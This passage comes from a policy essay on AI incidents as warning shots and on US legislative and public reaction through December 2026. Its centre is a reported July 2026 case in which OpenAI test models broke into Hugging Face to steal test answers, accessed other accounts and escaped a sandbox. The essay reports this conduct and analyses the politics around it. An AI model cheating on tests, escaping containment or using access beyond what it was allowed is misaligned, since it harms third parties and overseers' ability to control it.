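AI incidents may come much closer together than floods or financial crashes. The August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several from the preceding nine months. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its software to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but the urgency was gone within a month. Between December and February, someone used two companies' AI models to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In July a security firm described what may be the first ransomware attack that an AI carried out from start to finish. The last two cases got little attention.

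*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects about 1,000 reported AI incidents and hazards a month by 2030 in its middle scenario, and more than 2,500 in its worst. These figures extend a trend in reports of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of how often serious incidents will happen.

Frequent incidents could sustain concern, or people could get used to them. Suppose attention halves each month after an incident, and a new one happens every month. If each adds 100 units of attention, the monthly peak rises towards 200. But if each adds only half as much as the one before, because the story is no longer new, the peaks are 100, 100, 75, 50 and 31. The cases from late 2025 and early 2026 look more like the second pattern. The essay suggests another explanation, that incidents get noticed when someone with authority explains why they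 matter. Some of the ignored cases were known mainly through small security firms or a few pages in a long technical document.

### A technology that changes between incidents

Unlike the Dutch, who could plan for another storm from the same sea, AI planners may next face an incident involving a system with abilities that no earlier system had. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, warn that plans for one scenario rarely work well in another. Pandemic flu topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's plans did not anticipate a virus that spread widely through people without symptoms. After 2001, American planners wrote 15 national emergency scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

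One proposal is to prepare abilities that would be useful in many different emergencies. The method covers four kinds of threat, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI, with eight varied scenarios for each. Assessors then ask whether a particular government power would help, whether officials could use it in time and whether anything could replace it. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 powers, the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. At most two people rated each power, so the ranking is tentative.

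If they are right, a law that fits the last incident perfectly could leave a country badly prepared for the next. South Korea's rules for approving test kits worked in 2020 partly because COVID resembled MERS.

### Companies that ask for rules

Coffee's curve assumes that the regulated industry opposes regulation, but some AI developers have publicly asked for it or at least acknowledged AI's dangers. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that stronger evidence of imminent danger could justify much more significant action.

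Some critics see self-interest in AI developers' warnings. Lawfare describes "criti-hype", in which dramatic warnings about a technology also advertise its power. A developer can believe its warnings and still benefit from them. Large companies may also welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, much as the South Sea Company supported the Bubble Act.

Because AI companies are divided over regulation, a first law could be easier to pass than bank reform was. The better test of their support will come when agencies write detailed rules that would delay particular products. Mengesha and colleagues argue that competition tends to make companies abandon voluntary limits unless governments can check and enforce them.

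### Rivalry with China

CNAS warns that if an incident slowed American AI development, China could overtake the United States. Opponents of restrictions can use this argument after any incident. European officials have delayed bank rules for a similar reason, to protect their banks from American competition, but few people thought national survival depended on bank capital.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a warning shot alone would not slow a race between two rivals to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work people can. In the model, the first to deploy it wins everything, but a failure harms both equally.

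Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and has a 60 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side D. Deploying first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × D − 10, or 50 − 0.4D. Waiting while the rival deploys is worth −0.4D. Deploying is better by 50 no matter how large D is, because the side that waits suffers the same disaster. If D is 1,000, deploying is worth −350 and waiting is worth −400.

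A moderate AI incident could speed up the race to deploy. If each side thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 percent, and expects the rival to deploy if it waits, then waiting is worth −0.5D, where D is the harm from a disaster. Deploying is worth 50 − 0.4D, which is better by 50 + 0.1D. An incident that makes each side fear disaster more therefore gives it more reason to go first.

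The result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the two sides choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can last if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also assumes that a warning shot mainly changes beliefs about how bad a disaster would be. A warning shot could instead convince both sides that their systems are unlikely to be safe. In the example with equal chances of safety, waiting becomes better once that chance falls below 10 percent, because the expected prize no longer covers the cost of deployment.

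Tan concludes that a warning shot would help if it led governments to change the incentives, for instance by making developers post a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed an uncertified system, or by sharing the prize. Rivals have agreed on smaller steps before. Within months of Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents. They negotiated it through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed since 1957 and to which both already belonged. No international body yet has comparable standing and expertise in AI.

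## The political response to the OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data. They stole answers to the test they were taking and got into accounts on four other online services, but OpenAI (2026) reported no sign of wider damage.

That makes it a moderate AI incident, at the mild end of the category. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose AI was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models on July 21. A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

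### Two bills in two days

On July 23, members of the House of Representatives unveiled two bills. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had taken a dangerous action its developer did not intend (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)).

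The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues. It would require large developers to publish safety plans, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents to a new office in the Commerce Department. The heaviest duties would fall on roughly five companies. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning a single event with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the July break-in within 72 hours, but the harm was far too small to justify a suspension.

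Obernolte and Trahan took weeks, not two days, to write the FRONTIER Act. They had published a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the July bill as an updated version of part of that draft, revised over seven weeks. It also collects praise from supporters, including Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere but thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift".

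Other politicians used the incident to support ideas they already had. Before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Senator Mark Warner had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed.

On July 31, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), expressed concern that the company had apparently failed to notice and stop the attack as it happened.

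### The September alarm

Congress was still on its summer break in early September when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also publicly expressed fears about their companies' products.

On September 9, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the company also wanted global standards, even if they slowed the development of more capable models. Lehane borrowed Kingdon's metaphor, writing that "the AI policy window is open, for now" (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

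Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, were already working on a bill that insiders considered the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz described its subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, whereas in the OpenAI incident an AI broke into another company to cheat on a test.

After the July incident, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, and asked the company to answer 16 questions by October 1. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, also pressed for a vote on their 2025 bill to set up a federal programme for testing advanced AI. They wrote that recent cases of "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

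Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, planned a more drastic bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. By September 14, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three days later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

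Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess lasting until after the November midterm elections. In the Senate, the Republican John Kennedy promoted a narrow bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

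By September 29, the talks between Klobuchar and Cruz had stalled. Cruz said that without an agreement between the parties, his committee could not consider a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

California moved faster, and by mid-September Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two laws on auditing AI, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Under SB 813, the state has until January 1, 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new advanced models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and is meant to stop unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. Neither law requires a kill switch, unlike SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

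### Stronger bills after the election

In the autumn, opponents blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board, and President Trump made a voluntary agreement with AI executives. The Democrats won the midterms and will take control of Congress in January 2027.

By early December there were three serious federal bills on advanced AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

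- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent organisations, but a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm their models do to others unintentionally. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models become more capable.

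The last of these is the strongest and the only one with sponsors from both parties, although just one sponsor is a Republican. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

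The White House has gone further without waiting for Congress. Its SI Force set a December 31 deadline for the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors.

### Was it hype, and was existing law enough?

Some people thought AI companies were exaggerating the danger for their own benefit. Fortune pointed out that when a company admits its model hacked another firm unaided, it is also boasting about the model. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suspected an ordinary failure of OpenAI's controls and suggested that calling the test environment "highly isolated" might be marketing. Dubach argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the thousands of actions the models took "do not make a rogue AI", and that people should separate what the models did from what the surrounding systems allowed.

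If OpenAI's security was careless, stricter rules for test environments might help more than a power to shut down models. But the break-in was real either way. Hugging Face detected and reported it before knowing that OpenAI was involved, so the story did not begin as advertising by OpenAI. A company that fails to contain its own models needs outside checks, whether or not "rogue" is the right word for them.

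In September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He was responding to new warnings about extinction, so the remark doesn't show that he doubted the July break-in. He also argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

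The government's actions in June are good evidence that it had such power. Without needing a new AI law, it used export controls against Anthropic's most capable models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone until the government lifted the restrictions two weeks later.

Supporters of legislation replied that officials were using this power informally and mostly out of public view. Hawley was glad the administration was doing some testing but wanted a firmer process so that it would continue. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models, and a nonprofit sued to obtain it. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, wanted independent testing under strong federal standards. Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but thought the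 industry should write the rules first, and that Congress might then make some of them law.

The July incident also exposed a gap in the voluntary framework. Under Trump's June executive order, companies could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. One of the models involved in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Fortune that most AI regulation has the same weakness because it does not cover models that companies use only internally.

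People also drew opposite lessons from the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders needed AI models with fewer restrictions, because commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack. Robert Trager of Oxford University thought governments were more likely to restrict openly available models. OpenAI wanted stronger safeguards and wider use of AI for defence.

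### What the polls show

Most Americans wanted AI regulation before the incident. In May, 77 percent of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the subject (Balara, 2026, *Fox News Poll*). On July 20, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency. Support was already so high that the incident had little room to increase it.

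Polls on the pace of AI give the closest comparison of opinion before and after July:

- Before the incident, six in ten registered voters thought that the country's use of AI was moving too fast (Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*).
- In mid-September, half of voters in another poll said that AI was moving too fast (Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*).
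- In October, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast (Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026)).

These polls used different questions and samples, so a small change could be hidden among them. They show no sign of a large one.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found on September 30 that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival from AI, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Views of AI were already souring when Quinnipiac polled people in March, but the main findings of that poll concerned other subjects, such as jobs. By late September, people had also heard three weeks of warnings about extinction, so the later figures cannot be attributed entirely to the July incident.

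Republicans and Democrats had begun to diverge on AI before July. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). Trump returned to office between those dates, so some of this change probably reflects who was running the government.

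The table gives party figures from four polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports the first, and The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* gives its party split. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports the second, by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours regulation. The other two come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans.

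| Percentage who | Date | Republicans or conservatives | Democrats or liberals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | Before July 2026 | 53 | 77 | 24 |
| Support a formal review before advanced models are released | June 2026 | 64 | 76 | 12 |
| Call the risks of AI very serious | September 2026 | 29 | 53 | 24 |
| Worry about AI ending humanity | 2023 | 45 | 42 | −3 |
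| Worry about AI ending humanity | September 2026 | 44 | 61 | 17 |

Only the last two rows compare answers to the same question. Between those two polls, liberals became more worried about extinction and conservatives hardly changed, so a gap opened. Because the polls were three years apart, they don't show whether the gap grew after July. The 24-point gap on the seriousness of the risks is no larger than the gap on regulation was before the incident.

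Republicans and Democrats may disagree more about competition with China than about the danger of AI. In a September poll for Politico, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if doing so might cause it to fall behind, and Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

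### How much the July incident changed

The shift in Washington began at least three months before the incident. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a "remarkable shift" in AI policy to that announcement, most visibly among Trump officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks. The executive order, the export controls and the draft FRONTIER Act all followed in June. Obernolte and Trahan might well have introduced their bill that summer even if OpenAI's test had gone smoothly.

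Some of the later activity clearly resulted from the incident. The two letters to OpenAI were solely about it, and Lieu presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to a model that had "gone rogue". The incident also gave lawmakers a real case to cite, as Hawley and Blumenthal did two months later. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University predicted something like this the day after OpenAI's disclosure. He told Fortune that the incident might not lead to regulation on its own, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments".

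Warnings from AI company staff probably did more than the incident to revive the issue in September. People familiar with the Senate talks said that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the bill, and Solender described several new bipartisan efforts in the week after employees spoke out. The incident may have made the warnings about losing control of AI more effective by making them easier to believe, since a company had already briefly lost control of an AI system.

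Congress left Washington in the autumn for the midterms, which shortened the time for passing a law. The midterms also gave candidates a reason to talk about AI, and the party more worried about it will control Congress as a result. The election result could have contributed as much to the three December bills as the events of July did.

Stronger conclusions are hard to draw because every government heard about the incident at the same time, which leaves no comparison case like the unflooded neighbour. Congress was also away for much of the period when the incident's own effect should have been strongest, so a quiet August is weak evidence that lawmakers had lost interest.

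### Scoring the predictions

The table scores each of the eight predictions about a moderate AI incident on events up to December 4, 2026.

| Prediction | Score | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attention peaks within weeks | Too early to judge | New warnings arrived in September, so there have not been three quiet months |
| Many bills, few laws | Borne out so far | Dozens of bills in Congress, but no federal law regulating advanced AI |
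| New laws use old proposals | Borne out so far | California's two audit laws began as bills in 2025 |
| Reporting and response duties beat costly prevention | Borne out in California, undecided in Congress | California chose audits, but the December bills would let the government block models |
| Companies weaken rules in implementation | Too early to judge | California's deadlines are in 2028 and 2029 |
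| Views divide by party once one party owns the remedy | Too early to judge | The parties' voters differ, but both parties still have supporters of regulation |
| People read slight harm as proof of safety | Too early to judge | Polls show no sign of reassurance, but few repeated the same question |
| Protection falls below its old level mainly after costly responses | Too early to judge | Governments have had only five months |

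The successful predictions are less impressive than they look. Most bills in Congress fail in any year, so "many bills, few laws" was an easy prediction. California's legislature had been considering the ideas behind its two laws since early 2025 and might have passed them without the incident. The predictions were also compared with events that had already begun, which makes them weaker evidence than a forecast published in June, before the incident, would have been.

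Events have challenged the prediction about attention more than the others. Downs would expect interest to decline, but the proposals before Congress became stronger between July and December. Interest might still have declined without the September warnings and the election, which kept the subject in the news. If so, the earlier cases may be a poor guide to AI mainly because new alarms about it come so quickly. Counting news stories through a quieter period would help to settle this.

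The prediction about costly prevention could also fail soon. If Congress passes the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act in roughly its present form, the first major federal law will limit what companies may release. OpenAI's response to these bills will test its support for regulation, since Lehane called for mandatory rules before there was any bill text this strict.

The way people described the incident may have affected how much it reassured them. Lawmakers and journalists mostly talked about an AI that had escaped, which draws attention to what could have gone wrong. The hurricane experiments suggest that such descriptions prevent false reassurance but don't make people more cautious, which fits the polls on the pace of AI.

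Five months is too soon to see a rollback, since Congress took eight years to loosen Dodd-Frank. But an early proposal to override state AI laws might have reduced protection. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, and Bullock judged that this made it worse than no law at all. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower, but it would still have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports in California, New York and Illinois. If a court had then struck down the federal duties, those states could have ended up with less protection than before the incident. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws.
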